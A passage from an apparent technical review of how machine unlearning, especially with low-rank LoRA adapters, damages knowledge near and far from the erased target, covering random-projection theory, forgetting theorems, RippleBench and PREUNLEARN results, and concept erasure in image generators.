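Apart from the constant, the only difference from full fine-tuning is that x·x' becomes (Ax)·(Ax'), the dot product of the two inputs after A has reduced each to r numbers. Equivalently, the first step multiplies the full gradient by the random matrix AᵀA (Hu, Düngler and colleagues, 2026, *LoRA and Privacy*). On average, this matrix scales all directions equally, but any single draw distorts them.

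The size of the distortion depends on the rank. Let the entries of A be independent with variance 1/r, and let x and x' have length one. The average of (Ax)·(Ax') over draws of A is then exactly x·x'. If the two inputs are at right angles, each row of A contributes the product of two independent numbers with variance 1/r. Each product has variance 1/r², and r of them add up to a variance of 1/r, so the standard deviation is 1/√r. For inputs with cosine ρ, *Node Similarities under Random Projections* (2024) proves that the variance is (1 + ρ²)/r, which gives these values:

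| Cosine with the training input | Average overlap | Standard deviation, rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.354 | 0.125 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.126 | 0.044 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.412 | 0.146 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.063 |

Suppose that the activation for "a bowl of soup" is at right angles to the one for "a golf ball", and the model is trained on the golf ball. The first step of full fine-tuning would leave the layer's output on the soup unchanged. The first step with a rank-8 adapter typically changes it by about a third as much as it changes the output on the golf ball, and the two changes are as likely to go in opposite directions as in the same one. This cross-talk does not depend on what the inputs mean. Starting A with a different variance multiplies every overlap by the same factor, so the ratio between the two changes stays the same.

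A larger batch does not average out the cross-talk, because every example passes through the same matrix A. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) points out that the full gradient at initialization does not depend on the random values drawn for A, so the first step projects that gradient onto a random r-dimensional subspace, whatever the data.

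These figures assume plain gradient descent. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) approximates the early steps of Adam, which AdamW builds on, with a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. For a single training input, the overlap then becomes sign(Ax)·(Ax'). Its average is still proportional to the cosine between x and x'. For inputs at right angles, its standard deviation is about 1.25/√r times the average effect on the training input, or 0.44 at rank 8 and 0.16 at rank 64, so the cross-talk is slightly worse than with plain gradient descent.

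### Later steps and many layers

After the first step B is no longer zero, so A starts to change too. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) shows that the formula with a fixed A remains a good approximation while the steps are small, because it is the first nonzero term of the full dynamics. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) concludes that A acts more as a random perturbation than as a store of knowledge. This is clearly true for LoRA variants that freeze A, but in an ordinary adapter the extent to which it holds depends on how much A has changed.

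The simplest case is repeated training on one input x of length one, with its activation fixed. Every gradient for A is then a multiple of (Ax)xᵀ, computed with the starting A, so training turns A into A + κ(Ax)xᵀ for some number κ. This number starts at zero and grows as long as successive gradients point in similar directions. The correction on x', as a fraction of the correction on x, is

$$\frac{z+\kappa\rho}{1+\kappa}, \qquad z=\frac{(Ax)\cdot(Ax')}{\|Ax\|^2}$$

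where z is the accidental overlap from the random start and ρ is the true cosine. For example, let ρ be 0.1 and let an unlucky draw give z = 0.45. The fraction is 0.45 at first, 0.275 when κ reaches 1 and 0.135 when it reaches 9. Training therefore replaces random spillover with spillover that follows similarity. An adapter trained briefly or at a low learning rate keeps more of the random part.

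This calculation treats the activations as fixed, although adapters in earlier layers also change them. Some evidence suggests that the activations move little relative to one another. *What Should LLMs Forget* tracked the distance between retained examples and the forget set during one unlearning run. The distances changed by 1.1 per cent on average, and the order of the examples by distance hardly changed.

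A whole model has many adapted matrices, and Malladi and colleagues provide a way to combine them. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the model's output on another, as long as the network behaves almost linearly in its weights. Let f be a score that the model produces, such as the log-odds of an answer. For matrix l, let x_l be its input and h_l the gradient of f with respect to its output, with x'_l and h'_l for the second prompt. Treating each prompt as a single token, the kernel for full fine-tuning is

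$$K(x,x') = \sum_l (h_l\cdot h'_l)\,(x_l\cdot x'_l)$$

Two prompts interfere through a matrix only if both factors are nonzero. Similar activations do little harm if the two outputs depend on that layer in unrelated ways. Contributions from different layers can also have opposite signs and cancel. A cosine measured at one layer therefore predicts damage in the output only imperfectly.

For LoRA, Malladi and colleagues replace each x_l·x'_l with (A_l x_l)·(A_l x'_l), and show that the random projection keeps the kernel close to the original when the rank is high enough. The errors also partly average out across matrices, because each matrix has its own random A. With L matrices that contribute equally, the error's standard deviation falls from 1/√r to 1/√(rL). At rank 8 with 128 adapted matrices, four in each of 32 layers, it is 0.03 instead of 0.35. Real contributions are unequal, so the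 reduction is smaller. An adapter like the one for ELM, with rank 4 on four layers, has far fewer errors to average.

The kernel analysis may not hold for a whole unlearning run. Malladi and colleagues tested it on 14 language tasks and found that it often described fine-tuning well when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. Their theory assumes that the pretrained model already comes close to solving the task, so fine-tuning has little to change. Unlearning has to stop the model from giving an answer it learned in pretraining, which may take a much larger change.

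### A constant shift without a bias term

Some layers have a bias, a fixed vector that they add to their output whatever the input. An ordinary adapter has none, and BAx is zero when x is zero. It can still add nearly the same vector for every prompt if the activations have a large part in common. Write each activation as x = m + u, where m is the average over many prompts and u is what distinguishes this one. Then

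$$BAx = BAm + BAu$$

and the first term is the same for all prompts. If m is large compared with u, and A responds to it, BAx is close to BAm everywhere. The adapter then works much like a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers add to activations to push a model's behaviour in one direction.

The normalisation steps inside a language model do not prevent this, because they rescale each activation using its own entries and do not subtract the average over prompts.

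A shared mean m also raises the overlap between unrelated prompts. Suppose all activations have the same length, a share μ of each activation's squared length comes from m, and the rest of each activation is orthogonal to m. If those remaining parts have a cosine of c for two prompts, the full activations have a cosine of μ + (1 − μ)c.

| Cosine of the distinguishing parts | No shared mean | Mean has 10% of squared length | Mean has 50% |
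|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

When inputs share a large mean, the first training step on golf balls would give even the bowl of soup half of the golf ball's correction. A finished adapter could avoid this and suppress the target equally well by acting only on the part of the input that distinguishes golf balls, just as the row (t − 0.6n)/0.64 left the neighbour above unchanged. But only the retain term pushes training towards that solution.

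Ju and colleagues do not measure this shift, but their method is relevant to it. They find the directions that matter most for the retain set and remove them from the adapter's input. They compute these directions from the raw activations, without subtracting the mean, because the adapter also acts on raw activations. A large mean would dominate the computation, so their method should remove most of BAm along with the more specific overlaps. A later section describes measurements inside the model that address whether ordinary adapters add a constant shift.

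### Dolgova and Stich's theorems on collateral forgetting

The calculations so far concern one step or one input. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyse complete unlearning runs in models simple enough to solve exactly. They compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, rather than with the base model, so they count only damage that retraining would have avoided.

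Their first theorem is about linear regression, which predicts a number y as θ·x. It assumes normally distributed inputs, independent noise of variance σ² in the answers, and more training examples than dimensions. To forget one example x_f, the model takes T steps of gradient ascent on that example's squared error. Each step multiplies the error on x_f by a factor a = 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², and moves the prediction for a retained example x_q by 2η(x_q·x_f) times the current error on x_f. Adding up the steps and averaging over the noise gives the extra squared error on x_q compared with retraining:

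$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{x_q\cdot x_f}{\|x_f\|^2}\,\big(a^{T}-1\big)\right]^2$$

This omits a remainder that becomes negligible as the number of training examples grows. The extra error depends on the retained example only through its overlap with the deleted one. Because the overlap is squared, an example with a cosine of 0.6 has 36 times as much extra error as one with a cosine of 0.1. The extra error also grows exponentially with the number of steps. If x_f has length one and each step multiplies the error on x_f by 1.1, going from 10 steps to 20 makes the extra error 13 times as large, but the ratio of 36 stays the same.

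The second theorem covers training on random labels in logistic regression, a simple classifier, with at least as many dimensions as examples. Here the forget set can contain many examples. Without weight decay, unlearning affects a retained example x_q only through its projection onto the span of the forget examples, which is the part of x_q that a weighted sum of those examples can reproduce. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so it also shrinks all scores towards zero.

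Dolgova and Stich then add ordinary training on the whole retain set. In the limit of long training and vanishing weight decay, every example in the retain set recovers the score that retraining would give it, but a new input does not if part of its activation lies in the span of the forget set. The golf club, which is in neither data set, is one such input. The theorem therefore confirms, in a solvable model, what the form of the loss suggested earlier, that training on retain examples preserves behaviour on those examples more reliably than on similar inputs.

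Unlearning can reduce accuracy much more on inputs similar to the deleted ones than on others. Dolgova and Stich deleted half the pictures of couches from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. After gradient ascent, the network correctly classified 98.6 per cent of all retained training pictures but only 66.6 per cent of the retained couches, compared with 99.9 and 99.7 per cent after retraining. Unlearning with random labels gave 88.2 per cent accuracy on the retained couches. Replacing those labels with the predictions of a small network trained only on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones raised this to 97.4 per cent, which suggests that a more plausible target reduces the damage.

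None of this work covers low-rank updates. The theorems allow every coefficient to change, and the experiments train ordinary image classifiers. The first theorem extends easily to an adapter with a frozen A, because training B alone is the same regression with Ax in place of x. The squared overlap becomes ((Ax_q)·(Ax_f))², which averages ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/r over random draws of A for inputs of length one. After a few small steps of full-rank training, the expected damage at a cosine of 0.6 is 36 times the damage at 0.1. With the adapter, the ratio falls to about 15 at rank 64 and about 4 at rank 8, so a lower rank spreads the damage more evenly. If A also trains, the earlier calculation suggests that the gap between more and less similar inputs should gradually return.

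*GONE* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models after unlearning. The probability of the right answer differed by 10 per cent between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forget questions and the quarter least similar. The method includes a loss term that protects the facts at risk, so the difference might be larger without it.

### Predictions for real adapters

Near the target, damage should increase gradually as a prompt's activations become more similar to those of the forget set. Full fine-tuning should show the same pattern once it suppresses the target as well as the low-rank update does. Because the relevant similarity is inside the model, damage may also reach concepts that only share a word with the target, such as the naked mole rat. Retain examples should help most if they come from the affected neighbourhood.

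Far from the target, similarity should stop mattering, leaving a shift in roughly the same direction for every prompt. If the retain term works, this shift should be small. Almost any ordinary text should be enough as retain data, because the same m is present in all of it. This would explain why the ELM adapter reduced general knowledge to the level of guessing without a retain term, while a light retain term restored most of it. But fine-tuning without retain data could also damage general ability in other ways, and measuring the shift directly would help to separate these explanations.

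Rank should matter less than either of these. A low rank adds random cross-talk, which should be worst in adapters with few matrices and little training. This cross-talk should also change with the random seed, so two adapters trained on the same data from different starting values of A should damage the same neighbours but different unrelated prompts. A higher rank should reduce this randomness without removing the graded damage near the target.

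Comparisons between ranks can mislead if they keep the other settings fixed. Under plain gradient descent, the first step's average effect is proportional to (α/r)², so going from rank 8 to rank 64 with the same α and learning rate makes the effect 64 times smaller. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* also describes rank-stabilised LoRA, which divides α by √r instead of r. With that scaling, the same change in rank makes the effect 8 times smaller. AdamW reduces the difference between ranks. A high-rank adapter could still cause less spillover only because it has suppressed the target less, so a fair test must compare spillover at equal levels of suppression.

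## Tests in language models: knowledge near and far from the target

The theory predicts that spillover fades with distance from the target and then levels off. Testing this requires questions on topics at many distances, but most evaluations of unlearning report only a forget score, from questions about the target, and a score on a general benchmark, usually MMLU.

### What a general benchmark leaves out

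Averaging accuracy over all questions hides damage confined to a few of them. If unlearning lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points on 2 per cent of the questions and doesn't change it on the rest, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points.

*What Should LLMs Forget* reports tests on 15 versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, after unlearning meant to remove what the model knew about particular people, such as the novelist Stephen King. All 15 scored between 62.7 and 63.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with 63.3 for the original. On questions about neighbouring facts, the original scored 87.6 and the unlearned versions scored between 61.4 and 81.4. The version with the worst neighbour score had exactly the original's MMLU score, so checking only MMLU would have shown no damage.

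The question format may explain part of this contrast. The neighbour score measures how much of a reference answer the model reproduces in its own words, while MMLU only requires it to pick an option. The model with the worst neighbour score was also rewarded for refusals during training, so it may have refused questions whose answers it still retained. A user would get no answer in either case, but refusals may be easier to repair than lost knowledge.

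MMLU, a multiple-choice test, can also miss a loss of fluency. Che, Casper and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). One of the resulting models still scored 52 per cent on MMLU, down from 64, but its score on MT-Bench, which grades written answers to open questions, fell from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.3.

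### How RippleBench measures distance

Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to cover the range between the forget score and the general benchmark. They plot the loss of accuracy against distance from the target, giving the ripple curve defined in the first section. They started with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the topic behind each question, producing 584 distinct topics. For each topic, a search program retrieved the 1,000 most similar English Wikipedia articles. Claude then extracted facts from each article and wrote five questions from them. Filtering left 352,961 different questions.

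The search program turns each article into a vector, called an embedding, and compares these vectors. Rinberg and colleagues measure distance either by the cosine between two embeddings or by an article's rank in the search results. For influenza B virus, the first ten articles include other flu viruses, those around rank 50 to 100 include the rhinovirus, and those around rank 250 to 500 include herd immunity. Articles beyond rank 500, such as one on lists of films, are unrelated. The same rank can reflect different degrees of relatedness for different topics. Wikipedia has so many articles related to influenza that even the 400th may be closely connected, while for the Hadza people of Tanzania the 50th may already be unrelated.

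Rinberg and colleagues checked the process with 61 paid workers, who gave more than 5,200 responses in four experiments. When one topic was among the ten nearest and the other was far away, the workers picked the nearer one 85 to 97 per cent of the time. When both were far away, they did no better than chance, so small differences in rank among distant topics mean little. They answered 71 to 76 per cent of the questions correctly when shown the extracted facts and 46 to 48 per cent without them. They also matched both articles and questions to topics with at least 85 per cent accuracy. The workers were not specialists, so the biology part of the study used only questions that Claude had rated easy. The study therefore provides less evidence about harder questions.

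The models that Rinberg and colleagues tested had unlearned the whole field at once, but the benchmark measures distance from a single topic. An article far from anthrax can be close to smallpox, which is also a target, and each question appears at nearly eight distances on average. Some of the apparent damage far from one target is therefore damage close to another, which makes the curves look flatter than they should.

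The correct answers are also unevenly spread over the four options, with 44 per cent at C and 8 per cent at D. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect the measured losses, because the base model and the unlearned model are tested on the same questions. That holds if a model that has lost an answer guesses evenly among the options. But a model that had lost all the answers would score 44 per cent if it always picked C and 8 per cent if it always picked D.

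### Eight methods, one of them clearly an adapter

Rinberg and colleagues used the Llama models that Che and colleagues had released rather than training their own. The release included eight checkpoints, or saved stages of training, for each method. Every method used the same data, with 1,600 passages from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia articles as the retain set. The table gives the scores that Che and colleagues measured at each method's best checkpoint. Guessing would give about 25 per cent on WMDP-Bio.

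| Method | What the training does | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 70 | 64 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | 25 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RMU | pushes activations on forget texts towards a random vector | 26 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU+LAT | does the same under deliberate disturbance of the activations | 32 | 60 | 7.1 |
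| RepNoise | makes activations on forget texts resemble noise | 29 | 59 | 7.1 |
| ELM | imitates a novice's predictions | 24 | 59 | 7.6 |
| RR | turns activations on forget texts towards unrelated directions | 26 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | trains against simulated attempts to restore the knowledge | 28 | 54 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | removes the target's directions from the activations | 31 | 63 | 7.8 |

Of these eight methods, only ELM can be treated with reasonable confidence as evidence about adapters. Gandikota and colleagues designed it around low-rank adapters, and Gandikota also worked on the comparison by Che and colleagues. For the other seven, the method's name is not enough to tell whether adapters were used. Gandikota and colleagues trained RepNoise as a rank-64 adapter in their own comparison and trained RMU through adapters in one experiment, but both methods also work on a model's own weights.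 The curves for these seven are best treated as evidence about unlearning in general, so they don't justify blaming low rank for the damage from GradDiff or TAR.

### Damage near the target and far from it

All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target, and for most of them accuracy recovered as distance grew. With ELM, it rose smoothly back towards the base model's level. With TAR and GradDiff, accuracy fell steeply and stayed low at every distance. On MT-Bench, these two models had trouble producing fluent text at all, so their low accuracy probably reflects a general breakdown more than knowledge lost topic by topic.

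The amount of damage far from the target is less clear. In their conclusion, Rinberg and colleagues report noticeable losses on distant topics for all eight methods, but in an appendix they describe RR and PB&J as staying close to the base model on these topics, even late in training. Both descriptions could be true if "noticeable" includes small losses. They plot these results as curves but give no table of values, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

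MMLU is more informative here than the earlier example suggests. TAR and GradDiff have the lowest MMLU scores in the table, and RR and PB&J have the highest, so it gives a fair idea of the far end of the curve. It does not distinguish methods that differ nearer the target or during training. For example, ELM and RMU both score 59 per cent, although their curves developed quite differently.

Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell steadily across checkpoints with RMU, but with ELM it dropped sharply early in training and then partly recovered. The retain term could produce such a recovery, because early damage to performance on the retain texts raises the loss, which later steps then reduce. But ELM's recovery included questions near the target, so the model may have regained some of the knowledge the engineer wanted to remove. Choosing a checkpoint therefore means weighing spillover against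 the possible return of target knowledge, and the forget score alone doesn't measure spillover.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and RMU on Zephyr-7B. Each method's loss curves were nearly identical across models, and they conclude that the curve depends on the method, not the base model. This result supports the view that the training objective matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence against the view that spillover comes from how models store concepts, because the models learned from similar text and may well keep the same concepts close together. Zephyr-7B is also a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so the models are less varied than they seem.

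### Why the target can survive while its neighbours suffer

As mentioned in the first section, suppression is much weaker on the nearest Wikipedia topics than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap and suggest that current methods suppress particular wordings but leave the underlying concept largely in place. Some of the gap is harmless because the nearest article is sometimes the wrong one, as with the album called Agent Orange. But for the 2001 anthrax attacks, the nearest article is about anthrax as a weapon, and high accuracy there means that suppression is incomplete.

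The forget set that Che and colleagues describe came from biology papers, not from the test, although Rinberg and colleagues describe the original questions as items used in training. So the models cannot simply have learned to fail those exact questions. More likely, the original questions require the specialist detail found in such papers, while the Wikipedia questions require more basic facts about the same subjects. The retain set may also have widened the gap, because it consisted of Wikipedia text and so trained the models to preserve their predictions on that kind of writing.

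The human study does not rule out these explanations, because it found that the quality of the generated questions did not change with distance, whereas the gap is between the generated questions and the original ones. The gap is also much smaller when distance means the cosine between embeddings than when it means rank, because the first few ranks can cover very small differences in similarity.

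Spillover and incomplete suppression can occur together because activations reflect a text's style, its difficulty and the kind of document it resembles, as well as its topic. For example, a rank-one adapter might respond to the average activation of technical papers on anthrax. The cosines below are invented for illustration.

| Question | Cosine with the forget set | Share of the full correction | Wanted result | Actual result |
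|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical question about anthrax toxin | 0.9 | 90% | suppressed | suppressed |
| Technical question about a harmless immune protein | 0.6 | 60% | unchanged | partly suppressed |
| Everyday question about anthrax | 0.4 | 40% | suppressed | mostly intact |
| Question about French grammar | 0.1 | 10% | unchanged | nearly unchanged |

The adapter corrects the harmless technical question more than the everyday question about the target. Changing the adapter's strength would not help, because that scales every correction equally. Correcting the harmless question less and the target question more would require changing the adapter's direction, which means including everyday questions about anthrax in the forget set and technical immunology in the retain set.

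Suppressed answers can also return. Che and colleagues tried to restore the lost knowledge with 11 kinds of attack, which used special prompts or changed the activations or weights. After the most effective one, the ELM model answered 71 per cent of the WMDP questions correctly, as many as the base model. Gandikota and colleagues had found ELM more resistant when they tested it on Zephyr-7B, where further training on the forget set raised accuracy only from 29.7 to 42.2 per cent. The two tests used different models and attacks. In both, much of the knowledge was still there or easy to relearn, even though unlearning had already damaged knowledge near the target.

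### Damage to ordinary text, and whether it is predictable

Biological weapons are an unusual target, because the knowledge is hazardous, technical and spread over hundreds of topics. Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested more ordinary material in *PREUNLEARN*. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten groups by subject and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each group. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately in two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model on an altered version of its own predictions. Each saved model took up about 15 gigabytes, roughly the size of a whole model, so these runs probably changed all the weights and did not use adapters.

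Su and colleagues measured damage by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. If perplexity doubles, the model on average gives each token half its former probability. They compared three sets of passages: the forget set, other passages on the same subject, and passages on the other nine subjects. The table gives their results for gradient ascent on Llama, including a smaller check with multiple-choice questions written from the passages.

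| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

On average, the three layers ranked in the same order for both models and all three methods. These runs probably did not use adapters, so the pattern does not depend on low rank. Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell almost as much as on the same subject, and nearly a third as much as on the forget set. In theory, gradient ascent should cause a large loss everywhere, because it had no retain term to limit the damage.

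NPO and UNDIAL did much less damage, but they also unlearned much less, raising perplexity on the forget set by only 5 to 65 per cent. These figures therefore don't show that NPO would spare other subjects if training continued until it suppressed the target as strongly as gradient ascent did.

To compare runs of different strength, Su and colleagues divide the damage on an evaluation set e by the damage on the forget set f:

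$$\rho = \frac{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}$$

A value of 0 means that performance on the evaluation set does not drop, and a value of 1 means that it drops as much as performance on the target. Applying the formula to the average figures for gradient ascent on Llama gives about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects.

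They then tried to predict ρ before any unlearning. Their predictor used 80 features of the texts, such as length, vocabulary and the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. It did not use the model's gradients or the results of the run being predicted. For each model and method, they trained it on nine subjects and tested it on the tenth. The best of three statistical models explained between 58 and 89 per cent of the variation in ρ. Distance between the embeddings was the most useful feature, and sets further apart suffered less damage. These embeddings came from a small separate model, so even a rough outside measure of similarity helps predict where damage will fall.

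The range of 58 to 89 per cent somewhat overstates how well the method predicts damage, because it uses the best statistical model for each case, chosen after the results were known. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one statistical model explained 87 per cent of the variation in a test that rotated through the nine training subjects, but only 26 per cent on the tenth. The figures for ranking are also hard to reconcile. Su and colleagues report a rank correlation between predicted and actual damage of 0.93 for gradient ascent in one place and 0.54 for gradient ascent on Llama in another, although both come from the rotating test.

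The predictor also has to be trained on 90 finished unlearning runs for each combination of model and method. It would save work for someone who handles many requests with the same set-up, but not for someone training a single adapter. The result can be applied with less work by embedding the forget set, finding the subjects closest to it and adding text on those subjects to the retain set.

### Distance inside the model

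Embeddings from a separate program may not match the similarities that matter to the model being changed. *What Should LLMs Forget* instead uses the model's own activations from before the main stage of unlearning. Let h be the activation for a retained example, μ the average activation over the forget set, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the forget examples vary around that average. The distance is

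$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the spread of the forget set. A deviation of 2 adds little to the distance along a direction where forget examples typically vary by 4, but a lot along one where they vary by 0.5. It separated forget examples from retained ones better than the cosine or the straight-line distance did.

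Among the retained examples, those nearest the forget set changed most, as measured by the overlap in wording between answers before and after unlearning. This agrees with Dolgova and Stich's theorem about overlap, but on its own it is only a correlation. Nearby examples might change more for some other reason.

A further experiment tested the cause more directly by using the retain examples nearest the forget set more often than the others during training. With one training algorithm, this raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 and left forgetting about the same. With another, the score rose from 65.3 to 71.1 and forgetting became very slightly weaker. Retain data near the forget set therefore seems to help more than the same amount spread evenly, as the theory predicted. All these results come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers, and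 nothing indicates that the training used adapters.

### Distance, difficulty and the choice of subject

The model may also be less sure of its answers to questions near the target than to distant ones. Suppose unlearning lowers the log-odds of every right answer by 2 units. A right answer that led the best wrong one by 4 units would stay ahead, but one that led by 1 unit would fall behind. If narrow leads are more common in specialist biology than in general knowledge, accuracy would fall most near the target even though the log-odds fell equally for every question. Rinberg and colleagues found that the base model's accuracy was high at all distances, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the lead.

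Perplexity doesn't have this problem, since it reflects even changes in probability that are too small to alter an answer. The decline that Su and colleagues found is therefore better evidence of a real effect of distance, even though it has only three steps. But perplexity can also rise because a model has changed its style, with no loss of knowledge. The multiple-choice check covered only one model and one method, and the difference between the same subject and other subjects was less than one point.

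Rinberg and colleagues measured distance with article embeddings, Su and colleagues used groups of similar passages, and *What Should LLMs Forget* used activations. All three found more damage closer to the target, which is reassuring, but none of these measures captures logical dependence. If a model forgets that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, it may also fail to work out which patients should avoid the drug, even if the two facts appear in very different texts. Finding such losses requires questions written to test the connection.

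The subject matter is also narrow. Only RippleBench measures damage at many distances from the target, and its unlearning results all concern hazardous biology. Its forget set covers hundreds of topics that share vocabulary and methods with ordinary medicine, so spillover into neighbouring topics is especially likely. An adapter trained to suppress one novelist or one invented biography might damage a much smaller range of knowledge. The ELM curves, the only ones here that clearly come from a low-rank adapter, do not show whether it would.

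## Tests in image generators: neighbouring objects, styles and attributes

Image generators let researchers test unlearning on a much narrower target than hazardous biology, such as a single object. Researchers erase the object, generate pictures of neighbouring objects, and use a classifier to identify the object in each picture. They compare the results with the base model's pictures for the same prompts and random seeds. People can also inspect the pictures, and a visible error such as a golf club without its head is easier to interpret than a drop in multiple-choice accuracy.

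As in a multiple-choice test, small changes can go unnoticed, because a blurred labrador still counts if the classifier recognises the breed.

### Which neighbours suffer

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped the damage among 25 objects in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased concepts by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, apparently without an adapter. For each object they generated 500 pictures and recorded G, the share in which the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses. The damage to object j from erasing concept e is

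$$\Delta(e,j) = G_0(j) - G_e(j)$$

where G₀ describes the base model and G_e the model after erasing e. The values form a graph, with the concepts as nodes and the damage as the strength of the links.

Most of the strong side effects of erasing a concept are on closely related concepts. When Bui and colleagues erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, and put nothing in its place, the score for springers fell to zero. The scores for the four other dog breeds fell clearly, and almost all scores outside the dog group stayed the same. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small structure that holds a church bell. Their scores fell whatever Bui and colleagues erased, including guns, nudity, Taylor Swift and the style of Van Gogh.

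The base model drew a recognisable oboe or bell cote only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for most other objects. If every picture shifted slightly, as the theory predicts far from the target, the change would show first in objects that the model barely manages to draw. A special connection between oboes and nudity therefore seems unlikely. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the sensitive objects were the bell cote and the projector, which that model also drew poorly. The other distant objects may also have shifted without changing the classifier's answer.

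The graph is also asymmetric, since erasing one object can harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first. One object may take a larger update to erase than the other, and a smaller change is enough to stop the classifier from recognising a neighbour that the model draws less reliably. Overlap alone would not produce the asymmetry, because the cosine between two activations is the same in both directions.

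The Van Gogh result is the only evidence on styles here. It suggests that erasing a style doesn't affect most objects, but it doesn't show what happens to the most similar styles, such as those of other painters of the period.

Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, tested much closer neighbours. They erased single breeds of dog and single species of flower and bird, then tested the five classes most similar to each. In their comparison, ESD removed all nine targets completely, but a classifier then recognised only 4 to 48 per cent of the neighbours' pictures, with an average of 21 per cent. ESD normally changes the model's own weights, so damage on this scale can occur without a low-rank adapter.

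ESD appears to do little damage to more distant classes. Wójcik and colleagues report its accuracy on nine broad classes, such as cars and horses, after it erased a tenth class. Accuracy was 97 per cent when ESD changed only the cross-attention layers and 89 per cent when it changed the others, compared with 99 per cent for the base model. Different settings may explain part of the gap between 97 and 21 per cent, but the choice of neighbours probably explains more.

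Thakral and colleagues' own eraser, FADE, is a low-rank adapter. They first find the target's neighbours by generating pictures of many concepts and comparing the average picture embeddings. One term of the training loss pulls the adapter's prediction for the target prompt towards the neighbours and away from pictures of the target. A second term pulls that prediction towards the output for an empty prompt, and a retain term keeps the predictions for the neighbours steady. They report that FADE improves retention by at least 12 per cent over earlier methods. However, they seem to test the same five neighbours that the retain term protects, and Dolgova and Stich's theorem predicts the best results for those neighbours.

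They also plotted accuracy on other ImageNet classes against similarity to the target. With most methods, accuracy began to fall at a similarity of about 70 per cent. With SPM, which inserts one-dimensional adapters throughout the network, it didn't fall until about 90 per cent, and FADE did best. If a narrow bottleneck were the main cause of spillover, SPM should have been among the worst.

### What the target turns into

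The choice of replacement affects how far the damage spreads. The clearest adapter results come from UnHype, the system by Wójcik and colleagues from the golf ball example, but its adapters are unusual. A second network, called a hypernetwork, reads a vector that summarises the prompt and generates the matrices A and B for that prompt. Its training loss includes the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big\|H(c,s)-H(c,0)\big\|^2$$

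where H(c, s) is the set of adapter weights for a retained concept c after s simulated training steps, and H(c, 0) is the starting point at which the adapter does nothing. If this works perfectly, a prompt for a golf club gets an adapter of zero and the picture doesn't change at all. Spillover in UnHype therefore means that the hypernetwork has generated a working adapter for a prompt that should not get one.

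After erasing "a chain saw", Wójcik and colleagues generated pictures of a hand saw, a power drill, an axe and a lawnmower. When they had replaced the chain saw with an empty prompt, these neighbours lost their characteristic look and drifted towards odd textures, especially the hand saw and the drill. When they had replaced it with a suitable broader category, all four stayed visually intact. The golf ball example showed the same contrast.

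They scored the pictures of such neighbours with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. The score is the cosine between the picture's vector and the prompt's vector. The table covers five of the ten erased objects.

| Erased object | Neighbours' score, suitable replacement | Neighbours' score, empty prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 0.247 | 0.210 | −0.037 |
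| Cassette player | 0.227 | 0.203 | −0.024 |
| Chain saw | 0.242 | 0.220 | −0.022 |
| Golf ball | 0.254 | 0.236 | −0.018 |
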